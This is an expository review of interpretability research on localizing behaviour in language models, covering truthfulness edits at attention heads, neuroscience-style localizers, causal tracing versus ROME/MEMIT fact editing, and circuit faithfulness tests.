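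Training this kind of edit on all the heads gave an almost perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original method. The earlier finding that editing all heads brings no benefit was therefore due to a poor edit. Optimised edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well as editing all of them. Optimised edits at the random sets, which had seemed useless before, also did about as well in many cases.

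Sixteen heads might give the training enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the results of training the full model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work equally well, but with only 24 tried, the true number could be between about 70 and 430.

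### What success at random heads rules out

If an edit works equally well at random heads, its success gives no reason to think that truthfulness is located in the selected ones. A researcher who edits only the selected heads can't know whether others would have worked as well. This is a serious problem for the common practice of choosing a site, editing it and taking success as confirmation. Wang and Veitch's one clear example is enough to show that this inference is unsafe.

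Their experiments are compatible with truthfulness having a particular location in the unedited model, because an optimised edit can install a new mechanism. In the six-part model, training could make E output 1 on prompts about the Louvre, and the model would then answer "Seattle" as reliably as if the edit were at A. The fact about the Space Needle would still be in A and B, and E would have played no part in the original answer. This kind of addition is easy in transformers because every head can write to the residual stream.

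As Wang and Veitch write the edit, b, which sets where it writes, is restricted to the chosen heads, but a, which sets what it reads, is not. An edit "at" one head can therefore use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer to set its strength. It has 4,096 adjustable numbers for reading and 128 for writing. If another head in the layer carries information about truth, the edit can use that information and send the result through the chosen head. The experiment therefore shows that an edit can guide the answer by writing to one head, but not that the head's own activity is enough to guide it.

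The location also makes some difference to the success of an edit, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full training. Some of them may be too late in the model or write in unhelpful directions. For others, the training may simply have failed to find the best edit, a risk in any search of this kind. (The single-head edits needed a learning rate 20 times higher than the edit to all heads.)

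Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak sense of localization, in which the site is only a convenient intervention point, from a strong one, in which it is unique or at least necessary. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localized to a site that is no better than a random alternative. This holds for choosing where to steer but not for explaining the unedited model, since A and E are equally good places to edit, yet only A helps to produce the answer on ordinary prompts. To find out whether the selected heads also help to produce the behaviour on ordinary prompts, a researcher would have to remove their contribution from the unedited model and compare the loss with that from removing matched control sets.

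They similarly argue that monitoring a few heads for safety can't be reliable when changes elsewhere can alter the behaviour. This is a good objection if someone may retrain or tamper with the model after choosing the heads. It is weaker for a model that stays fixed, where a probe can give useful warnings without detecting the mechanism itself, as long as the correlation it learned still holds.

The selected heads do keep a small advantage on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. Optimised edits at these heads scored slightly better than edits at random heads, although the gap was smaller than under the original method. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows", as opposed to what it writes, but caution that the evidence isn't rigorous. A simpler explanation is that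 the probes were trained on fixed answers of the same kind. Choosing heads that separate such answers may help an edit on a test that scores them, whether or not the heads represent truth more generally.

### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have long used contrastive selection to find brain regions. To locate a person's language network, they scan the brain while the person reads sentences and lists of non-words, and select the areas that respond more to sentences. They call this procedure a functional localizer.

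AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied contrastive selection to language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and ranked units by a Welch's t-test comparing their activity on the two sets. A unit is one number in the residual stream after one layer, so a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096 has 131,072 units. They labelled the top 1%, about 1,310 units in that model, as its language network.

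Setting these units to zero left the models unable to write coherently. Given "The quick brown fox", an intact model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", while Mistral-7B without its language units produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Zeroing the same number of random units usually left the sentence intact. Across ten models and three language benchmarks, removing 0.125% of units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations when the units were language-selective and by 0.1 when they were random. With small numbers of units, the selected ones also predicted activity in the human language network better than random ones did.

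These results show that the selected units matter, but not that they matter for language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its instructions, so it fails every task given in words. In people, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. The language models show no such separation, so ablating the units can't establish whether they handle language or are machinery like N, which every prompt needs.

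Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) make this objection in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on activation differences is prone to selecting these outliers, and that zeroing them would explain the collapse even if the model had no language network.

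The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Large activations alone do not raise a unit's t-value, because the test divides by the unit's variability. Outliers would be selected only if they responded consistently to the difference between sentences and non-words, and it is unclear whether they do. But if even a few of them are in the top 1%, zeroing them could do most of the damage, and random sets would rarely include them, just as a random set of weights would rarely include the single critical weight in Llama-7B. A better control would remove units that have equally large activations but don't distinguish sentences from non-words, or set the selected units to their average activations instead of zero.

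The residual stream creates another mismatch between the top 1% and a random 1%. It carries values forward, so a position that distinguishes sentences from non-words after one layer is likely to do so after the next, and the top 1% may include the same position at many layers. Zeroing it at all of those layers erases nearly everything the model writes there, whereas a random 1% rarely includes the same position repeatedly.

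Hanna and colleagues instead looked for a language network by comparing the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested uses of language, such as recalling a capital city. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appeared in at least one of the two. The median was 0.15 for pairs of form tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs, so the circuits for form hardly resembled a single shared network. However, the form circuits worked better on each other's tasks than on the five tasks about use, which suggests some common mechanism that counting shared connections does not capture.

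### Theory of mind and mathematics

The evidence is weaker for more specific abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed a localizer for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It contrasts ten stories about a person who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Another localizer contrasts hard and easy arithmetic. Removing the selected units had the expected specific effect in only four of ten models for theory of mind and three of ten for mathematics.

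A larger study from the same laboratory did not confirm even this. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, with 15 random draws per model. Zeroing the top 1% did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any benchmark, and on one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the bottom 1% did significantly more damage than zeroing the top 1%. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the units selected for mathematics hurt performance more than zeroing those selected for theory of mind.

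The last result is the most damaging for the localizer because it comes from the comparison between abilities that the method is supposed to support. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the contrasts are too narrow, since ten pairs of stories, or sums with only addition and subtraction, may pick out features peculiar to those examples. They also scored the models' written answers, whereas the earlier study compared the probabilities of fixed options, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

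*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It applied several theory-of-mind localizers to 20 models and found that, on average, the selected units contributed causally to pragmatic reasoning, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It used the least active units as its control, but given what Jamaa and colleagues found about such units, random sets matched in activity would make a clearer comparison.

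### Damage that resembles a stroke

Some researchers hope to use damaged language models to study aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury such as a stroke. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares a damaged model with 278 patients who had each named 175 pictures. It sorts the responses into seven categories, including correct names, related words (such as "corn" for peas), invented words and no response.

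The model was LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images. In each experiment they chose one of its 40 layers, selected between 10% and 100% of the layer's units at random, and added noise to the weights connected to those units:

new weight = old weight × (1 + random noise)

The study tested 4,000 settings, combining ten noise levels, ten proportions and 40 layers, with 50 random seeds each. For 97.8% of patients, at least one of these 200,000 runs matched the patient's results in six or more of the seven categories. Choosing the best of so many runs raises this figure. With the setting fixed for each patient and the median taken over seeds, the figure was 55.8%.

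They then replaced the random units with units a localizer had selected for responding most distinctively during picture naming. On a shared set of 20 seeds, the results were almost identical.

| Units damaged | Six or more categories matched | All seven matched |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the localizer | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Random | 59.4% | 37.4% |

The resemblance to patients therefore does not support the idea that the localizer had found the model's naming units. Yang and colleagues conclude only that their main result does not depend on which units they damage. They limit this conclusion to the patients as a group and do not claim that the two kinds of damage are equivalent for each patient or setting. They also caution that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms, and that they used a single naming test in English. The model also rarely made a common patient error, saying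 a real word that sounds like the right one.

The measure is also too coarse to reveal modest differences between units. A model matched a patient on invented words if their counts differed by no more than about 23. The average patient produced only 14, so a model that never invented a word would match an average patient in that category. The two sets of units also overlapped. In five of the six patients whose individual settings Yang and colleagues list, the best match involved damage to at least 60% of the layer, and a random 60% of a layer contains, on average, 60% of the units a localizer selects. Repeating the comparison with 1% of units, the proportion used in the language-network studies, would nearly eliminate the overlap.

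## Whether localization predicts where a fact can be edited

Wang and Veitch found that an edit for truthfulness could work as well at random attention heads as at the selected ones. A similar dispute began two years earlier over editing facts in MLP weights, the main practical use of localization so far. The best-known methods for rewriting a fact use causal tracing to choose which layers to change. They assume, reasonably, that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. If that is true and tracing finds where the fact is stored, a fact with a strong trace at some layer should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak one.

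### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to develop two editing methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer). Both change the MLP's second matrix, W, and treat it as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, so it identifies the subject. The value v = Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream, and on this view it contains the model's stored information about the subject.

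Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, set out the mathematics. First, gradient descent finds a new value v\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces v at the chosen layer. A formula then gives a change Δ to W that moves the output for k towards v\* while disturbing other outputs as little as possible. For a single fact it is

Δ = r kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)⁻¹, where r = v\* − Wk

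C, estimated from a sample of text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives. Making C larger protects existing associations but weakens the new one. The change has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in the keys and can only add multiples of a single vector, r.

An edit also tends to change other subjects with similar keys. For example, suppose keys have two entries, the edited subject's key is k = (1, 0), and C is 0.25 times the identity matrix. Then kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ = (0.8, 0), so the edited subject receives 80% of the intended change r. A subject with the key (0, 1) receives none of it, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives an unintended 48%.

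MEMIT applies the same formula to many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. With five layers, it edits the first to produce a fifth of the required change. It then recomputes the keys and the change still needed, edits the second layer to produce a quarter of that, and continues until the edit to the last layer produces all that remains.

Neither step chooses the layer. Meng and colleagues chose it from tracing results averaged over many facts, then used the same layer for every fact. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default. Recent methods still work this way. *Moir* (2026) traces six models and has MEMIT edit the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect in each model. In Qwen3, one of the six, training to follow instructions moved the peak effect from layer 8 to layer 14. That training probably did not move the model's facts up six layers,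 so the trace may depend on how the model handles the prompt as well as on where it stores facts.

The editing procedure does not require the old fact to be in W. Gradient descent searches for any value at the chosen layer that changes the answer, and the formula writes that value into W.

### Three scores for an edit

An edit should change the answer to the original prompt, carry over to other wordings of it, and leave answers about other subjects unchanged. Hase and colleagues measure each of these on a scale where 1 is a perfect result. In one example, they edit a model to say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Let p be the probability of "Sweden" before the edit and p\* the probability after it.

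- The rewrite score is (p\* − p) / (1 − p) on the original prompt, the share of the possible increase that the edit achieves.
- The paraphrase score is the same quantity averaged over other wordings, which keep the subject's name and put some unrelated text in front of it.
- The neighbourhood score is 1 − |p\* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|) on prompts about similar subjects that share the original answer, such as another university in Spain. The denominator is the largest change that was possible.

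Suppose the edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.95 on the original prompt. The rewrite score is 0.94 / 0.99 = 0.95. If the edit also raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.26 on a prompt about another Spanish university, the neighbourhood score is 1 − 0.24 / 0.98 = 0.76.

Other papers measure the same things but score them differently. Some check how many of the new answer's tokens the model predicts correctly, while Park and Jo check whether the answer appears in the text the model writes. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

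### Tracing and editing 652 facts in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing only on averages, plotting both against layer. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing and editing agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one with a window of five MLP layers, and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers between the first and the last. This gave them a fractional tracing effect and a rewrite score for each fact and layer.

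At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains.

| Predictor of the rewrite score | Variance explained |
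|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the trace of the particular fact adds 0.1 percentage points. The result was much the same for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and zeroing representations instead of restoring them.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because most of the variance must come from failures at the last layer. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Edits at the last layer fail because ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's name, and no later attention layer can carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeds, so there is little variation for tracing or anything else to predict.

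Their experiments with other editing methods partly address this objection. They repeated the analysis with MEMIT and with constrained fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights in one layer or five by gradient descent but limits how far each weight can move. Across these methods and several versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left far more variance for tracing to explain than in the original analysis, but including the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

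### Four altered editing problems

Tracing may fail to predict editing success only because replacing a fact is the wrong test. Knowing where a fact is might help someone erase it, even if it doesn't help them write a new one. Hase and colleagues therefore changed the editing problem in four ways to bring it closer to what tracing measures.

| Problem | Prompt | What the edit must do |
|---|---|---|
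| Original problem | Clean | Raise the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Raise the probability of whatever the model answers when the subject is noised |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Lower the probability of the true answer, "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Raise the probability of "Spain" further |
| Fact Forcing | Subject noised | Raise the probability of "Spain" despite the noise |

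Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is almost the same as the tracing experiment, except that it changes weights instead of restoring an activation. With fine-tuning, adding the tracing results to the choice of layer explained about 3% more of the variance in editing success, compared with at most about 1.5% more in the other problems. The gain was statistically significant, but always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using the traces to choose one.

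Comparing the problems also shows that the noised subject, which Fact Forcing shares with tracing, made the difference. Results were similar whether the edit promoted a true or a false answer, and whether it raised or lowered a probability. The results for Fact Erasure matter most in practice, because people who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model often begin by trying to locate it.

### Stores that cannot produce a new answer

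In the six-part model, a correct trace can be a poor guide to where to edit. Suppose an output of 2 means a new answer, "Portland", and an editor wants to raise the output on the Space Needle prompt from 1 to 2 by changing one part's rule in any way. Changing A or B cannot do this. Even if A outputs 100, R = min(1, 100 + 1) is still 1. But the editor can make R output 2 (2 × 1 + 0 = 2), N output 2 (1 × 2 + 0 = 2), or E output 1 (1 × 1 + 1 = 2).

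The last column of the table gives the equivalent of Fact Forcing, in which the editor has to raise the output from 0 to 1 on the corrupted prompt.

| Part | Tracing effect | Can raise 1 to 2, clean prompt | Can raise 0 to 1, corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Yes |
| B | 1 | No | Yes |
| R | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| N | 0 | Yes | No |
| D | 0 | No | No |
| E | 0 | Yes | Yes |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the correlation between tracing and successful editing is −0.33 in the first problem and 0.71 in the second. The traces are the same in both cases, and they correctly show which parts can bring the old answer back. Whether that information helps depends on what the editor wants to do. (This compares parts of one model, whereas the correlations in GPT-J compare facts at one layer, so the toy model illustrates the mismatch but doesn't predict its size.)

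### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing reveal different things. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact as the model runs, while editing shows where a change to the weights will alter the model's output. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. If so, an edit at one layer may override information that the model gathers at several others. They find this surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones and models generally break when someone swaps their layers.

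They credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better, on average, than at other tokens. But they doubt the common practice of confirming a localization claim by editing the part of the model where the fact is said to be, as Dai and colleagues did with knowledge neurons. If where a fact is stored and where it can be edited are different questions, a successful edit adds no evidence about where the fact was.

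Their paper often describes the traced layers as the place where a fact "is stored", but tracing cannot show this, because R gets the same trace as A and B without storing anything. The experiments therefore show that *tracing* does not predict where editing works. They do not show whether a fact's true location would predict it, because nobody knows that location in GPT-J.

### Fixed layers that suit most facts

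If the layer matters much more than the individual fact, one layer might suit nearly every fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) looked for such a layer by editing every fact at every layer in three models, using five datasets and R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They then compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all of them at the single layer with the best average. They call a layer "golden" if the second approach does about as well as the first.

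In 5 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the two policies did not differ significantly. In most of the others the gap was small, and editing the golden layer got more than 95% of the new answer's tokens right. The hardest case for GPT-2 XL was WikiBio, which requires long biographical statements.

| How to choose the layer (GPT-2 XL, WikiBio) | Share of new answer's tokens correct |
|---|---|
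| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 |
| Best fixed layer | 0.826 |
| Layer Gradient Analysis | 0.748 |
| Averaged causal tracing | 0.689 |

The best fixed layer was layer 19. A search on about 30 other biographies picked the same layer, so finding it doesn't require testing on the same facts. A layer chosen on one dataset also worked well on the others, with an average drop of less than 0.02. The best layers differed more between models than between datasets.

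Layer Gradient Analysis, in the third row, is Datta and colleagues' shortcut for finding a golden layer without making any edits. For each trial fact, it takes the gradient of the model's error on the old answer and on the new answer, with respect to one layer's weights, and scores the layer by

score = sum over trial facts of (gradient for old answer · gradient for new answer)

The method discards outliers and chooses the remaining layer with the highest score. On WikiBio, it closed somewhat less than half of the gap between tracing and the best fixed layer, and it ran 30 to 60 times faster than brute force. Tracing sometimes took about as long as trying every layer, so in those cases there is little reason to use it.

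They justify the score by how easily a layer can be changed. Let g be the gradient for the new answer. To a first approximation, the smallest change in weights that reduces the error on the new answer by δ has length δ/|g|. A high score guarantees that |g| is fairly large, so a small change is enough, and a small change should do less damage elsewhere. This argument doesn't require the layer to store the old fact, and |g| alone seems a more direct guide. When they used |g| alone to choose layers on WikiBio, they found equally good layers in two of the three models but a much worse one in GPT-2 XL, so the gradient for the old answer helps in some way the argument doesn't explain.

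Averaged tracing still does better than picking layers at random. The next table compares its results on ZSRE, a set of short factual questions, with the mean for three random layers. Each cell gives accuracy on the original prompt, then on a paraphrase.

| Model | Random layers | Tracing | Layer Gradient Analysis | Best fixed layer for that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.854 / 0.592 | 0.967 / 0.747 | 0.985 / 0.815 | 0.999 / 0.884 |
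| LLaMA2-7B | 0.958 / 0.812 | 0.959 / 0.886 | 0.963 / 0.899 | 0.967 / 0.918 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.820 / 0.769 | 0.858 / 0.704 | 0.954 / 0.880 | 0.976 / 0.929 |

Layers chosen by tracing beat the random layers in every comparison except paraphrases in Gemma3-12B. In LLaMA2-7B, the methods perform about equally on the original prompt because editing almost any layer works. The best fixed layers for GPT-2 XL across the five datasets all fell between 15 and 19, close to the peak near layer 15 that Meng and colleagues had found by tracing. Averaged tracing therefore identifies roughly the right region of that model, even though the exact layer it selects can be a poor choice for editing.

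The best layer to edit also depends on the score used. For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, editing layer 19 worked best for producing the new answer, while editing the last layer, 47, worked best for preserving unrelated facts. The last layer had the best score for preserving other facts on all five datasets, presumably because edits there change very little. Layer 37 had the best average across all the scores.

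Datta and colleagues show that one good layer can replace most of the search for the best layer for each fact. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters far more for editing than the trace does. Datta and colleagues don't test whether a fact's trace predicts its best layer.

### Localization methods that agree with each other

Tracing might predict editing poorly because it is a poor localization method, in which case another method might do better. Park and Jo compared three localization methods in LLaDA and Dream, two masked diffusion models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, reading the text in both directions, whereas GPT-J writes from left to right. Tracing still found the usual site, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, although the peaks were lower than in comparable left-to-right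 models.

They also scored each layer by gradient attribution and by ablation, zeroing ten neighbouring MLPs at a time. To measure editing success, they applied MEMIT edits to four layers at a time across the model and recorded how often the model gave the new answer. The table shows rank correlations across layers, where 1 means the layers have the same order under both measures.

| Tracing compared with | LLaDA | Dream |
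|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Ablation | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of editing | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The three localization methods agree closely in both models. Editing success follows their scores in LLaDA but only weakly in Dream, where edits still work well in later layers after the scores have dropped. Agreement between localization methods therefore does not guarantee that they have found the best place to edit.

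Neither editing correlation is strong evidence by itself. Neighbouring windows share most of their layers, so the curves are smooth and contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. In Dream, edits succeed over such a wide range of layers that the ranking depends partly on small differences. The localization and editing scores also came from different sets of facts, so the comparison concerns average patterns across layers and can't contradict the result for individual facts. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing every window directly.

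Their later experiments show that an edit can fail at a good site. When the new answer was a single token, editing worked nearly as well in the diffusion models as in the left-to-right ones. In LLaDA, success fell to 59.5% for answers of two tokens, 32.5% for three and 26.5% for four. The model would write "dance" or "trit" instead of "trance", getting only one of the two tokens right. The location was the same throughout, but gradient descent had optimised the edit for answers that were still entirely blank, so it was less reliable once the model had filled in some of the tokens. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance. A researcher who had tried only the first version of the edit would have underrated the site, just as a poor edit had made random heads look useless for truthfulness.

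### Studies in which tracing helped

Several papers from 2026 report that tracing did help researchers choose where to edit. The most substantial evidence is in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They edited rules from mathematics and physics, for example changing the formula for a geometric mean from √(a × b) to √(a + b). Each of their 200 rules appears as a formula, a description in words and a numerical example. In GPT-J, the average traces for formulas and descriptions peaked at layers 2–4, while those for numerical examples peaked at layers 13–15. Three other models showed a similar split. The researchers therefore made one edit in the early layers for formulas and descriptions and another in the middle layers for examples.

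On their main test of whether a model can apply the new rule to numbers, placing the edits according to the traces raised accuracy from 50.6% to 63.9% in Qwen2-7B and from 35.5% to 40.4% in LLaMA-3-8B, compared with making separate edits in one fixed group of layers. These gains are sizeable, but they may have come from keeping the edits apart rather than from the traced positions. The fixed version put all the edits into the same layers, where they could interfere with each other, while the traced version divided them between two groups. Wang and colleagues didn't try the reverse arrangement, with examples in the early layers and formulas in the middle, or two groups chosen at random. Either would have shown whether the traced positions matter or separating the edits is enough.

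Location also explains little of the paper's largest improvement. On a test of whether the new rule holds across all three forms, MEMIT scored 19.6% in Qwen2-7B and the full method scored 87.6%. But a version of the method that edited all three forms at the fixed layers scored 82.5%.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers to edit in a model that handles both images and text. On questions that follow logically from the edited fact, editing the last three layers gave 70.9% accuracy, editing the traced layers gave 75.0%, and the paper's own method gave 76.3%. Tracing did slightly worse than the last three layers at leaving unrelated details of the same image unchanged, with 17.4% against 19.8%. Like the last layer of GPT-J, the last three layers are a weak baseline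 because little of the network remains to use the change. Comparing tracing with a fixed choice of middle layers would have been a harder test.

Their own method does choose layers separately for each fact. Before any edit, it measures how much each MLP in the second half of the model raises the probability of the *new* answer, then edits the layers that raise it most. The method's small advantage over tracing gives some support to choosing layers fact by fact, but not to choosing them by where the old fact is located.

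Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, make the strongest claim for tracing, on the weakest evidence. They traced facts in a version of Qwen2-Audio that answers spoken prompts and has separate stacks of layers for audio and language. They then edited the three layers in each stack with the largest average effects, using either the first or the last word of the subject as the key. The score in the table combines success on the original prompt, success on paraphrases and preservation of neighbouring facts. The unedited model scores 29.1.

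| Where the edit goes | Strongest trace | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio layers, first word | 71.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Audio layers, last word | 71.1 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Language layers, first word | 51.8 | 32.3 | 51.5 |
| Language layers, last word | 56.5 | 57.6 | 63.9 |

They conclude that layers and words with larger tracing effects give better edits. Only the second row follows that order. In the third row, the second-ranked layer barely improves on no edit, and in the last row, the third-ranked layer does best by a wide margin. They tested no layers with weak traces, so the experiment can't show that layers with strong traces are better to edit.

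All three papers compare averages, and none tests whether a fact with a stronger trace at some layer is easier to edit there. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Averaged tracing can identify a useful band of layers even if differences between individual traces don't predict editing success. This may be because of how information moves through the model. A restored activation or an edited value at the subject's name can affect the answer only if it is in an early enough layer for attention to carry it to the end of the prompt. Both tracing effects and editing success will therefore decline in later layers, wherever the model stores its facts.

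The same reasoning applies to token positions, where tracing has predicted best. Park and Jo found that edits in their diffusion models worked best at the last token of the subject's name, fairly well at the first, and much worse after the name. Averaged tracing had identified the same token. Someone might also have guessed the last token without tracing, because it is the first position where a left-to-right model has the whole name.

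### Using an edit to locate knowledge

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) reverse the usual order by using an edit to find knowledge. They edit a fact with MEMIT, compare the model's internal activity before and after, and treat whatever changed as related to the fact. In their main example, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome.

They describe the activity of Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the model's MLPs using about 426,000 features, few of which are active on any one prompt. They then build a graph of how the active features influence each other and the answer. Features that disappear after the edit are candidates for representing the old answer, and those that appear are candidates for representing the new one.

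Averaged over 500 edits, 94% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as having appeared after a single edit. To narrow this down, the researchers measured how much features changed on prompts about neighbouring facts, which the edit should leave alone, and kept only the features whose change exceeded nearly all of those changes. That left 14% of the graph on the side of the new answer and 3% on the side of the old one.

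To test their selection, they changed whole groups of features at once in the unedited model, for 24 edits. As a baseline, they used groups of the same size chosen only for their influence on the answer. The table shows how far changing the top 5% of features moved the relevant answer's score. For the old answer, a more negative number is better.

| Goal | Features from Circuit-Diff | Most influential features |
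|---|---|---|
| Promote the new answer, all features | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Promote the new answer, filtered features | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Suppress the old answer, all features | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress the old answer, filtered features | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The method clearly helps promote the new answer. But MEMIT put that answer into layers the researcher chose in advance, so these features may show how the edit works rather than how the model stored the original fact, as with an edit at E in the six-part model.

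The features that vanish are better evidence about the original fact, but on these the method roughly ties with the baseline before filtering and does worse afterwards. The transcoder also fits the edited model less well. A score for how completely its features account for the answer fell by about 0.3 on the edited prompts but hardly at all on neighbouring ones, so some features may seem to vanish or appear only because the transcoder no longer describes the model accurately.

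## Whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour

Most of the experiments so far change one component or a small group and leave the rest of the model running normally. Proposing a circuit means making the larger claim that a particular set of components and connections carries out a task together.

To test this claim, researchers run the model on a clean prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and compare the output with that of the intact model. The closer the two outputs are, the more faithful the circuit. When the task is to choose between two answers, a common score is the logit difference recovered:

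recovered = 100% × (right logit − wrong logit, circuit alone) / (right logit − wrong logit, full model)

A score of 100% means the circuit's output favours the right answer over the wrong one by as much as the full model's does. A score below 0% means it favours the wrong answer. The circuit is supposed to reproduce the model, so a score of 130% is as much an error as one of 70%.

### The circuit for completing names

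The best-studied example is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which supplies "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, after Mary's grammatical role. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of such prompts, and the average difference across all prompts is 3.56.

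Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect the answer directly and then the heads that affect those. They ended up with 26 heads, which they interpret as a procedure in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

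The 26 also include the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer.

With the other heads replaced by their averages, the circuit of 26 heads recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short. All the MLPs were still running, however, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore enough only together with the MLPs.

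The three-step procedure also predicts that repeating both names should cause errors, because it finds the answer by discarding the repeated name. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is evidence about the intact model, which a faithfulness score can't provide. However, Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

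### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses. In the six-part model, if the circuit is {A, R} and every other part takes its corrupted value, the output is min(1, 1 + 0) × 1 + 0 = 1. This is a score of 100%, although the circuit omits B.

Wang and colleagues therefore add two criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit with the parts K removed. F(C) is the average logit difference when only C runs normally.

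- A circuit is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit. Removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model should do the same damage.
- A circuit is minimal if, for every part v, there is some set K of its other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each part should matter at least once certain others are gone.

The circuit {A, R} is not complete. Removing A takes the circuit's output to 0, while the model still outputs 1 because of B. The circuit {A, B, R} is complete and minimal, since A and B each matter once the other is removed. Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 24 score 100% under resampling, and {A, B, R} is the only one of the 24 that also meets both conditions.

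Real circuits are much harder to check, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Removing random subsets, or whole classes of heads, had similar effects on the circuit and the model. But a search for the worst cases found subsets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore misses something important, and they could not interpret most of the subsets that revealed this.

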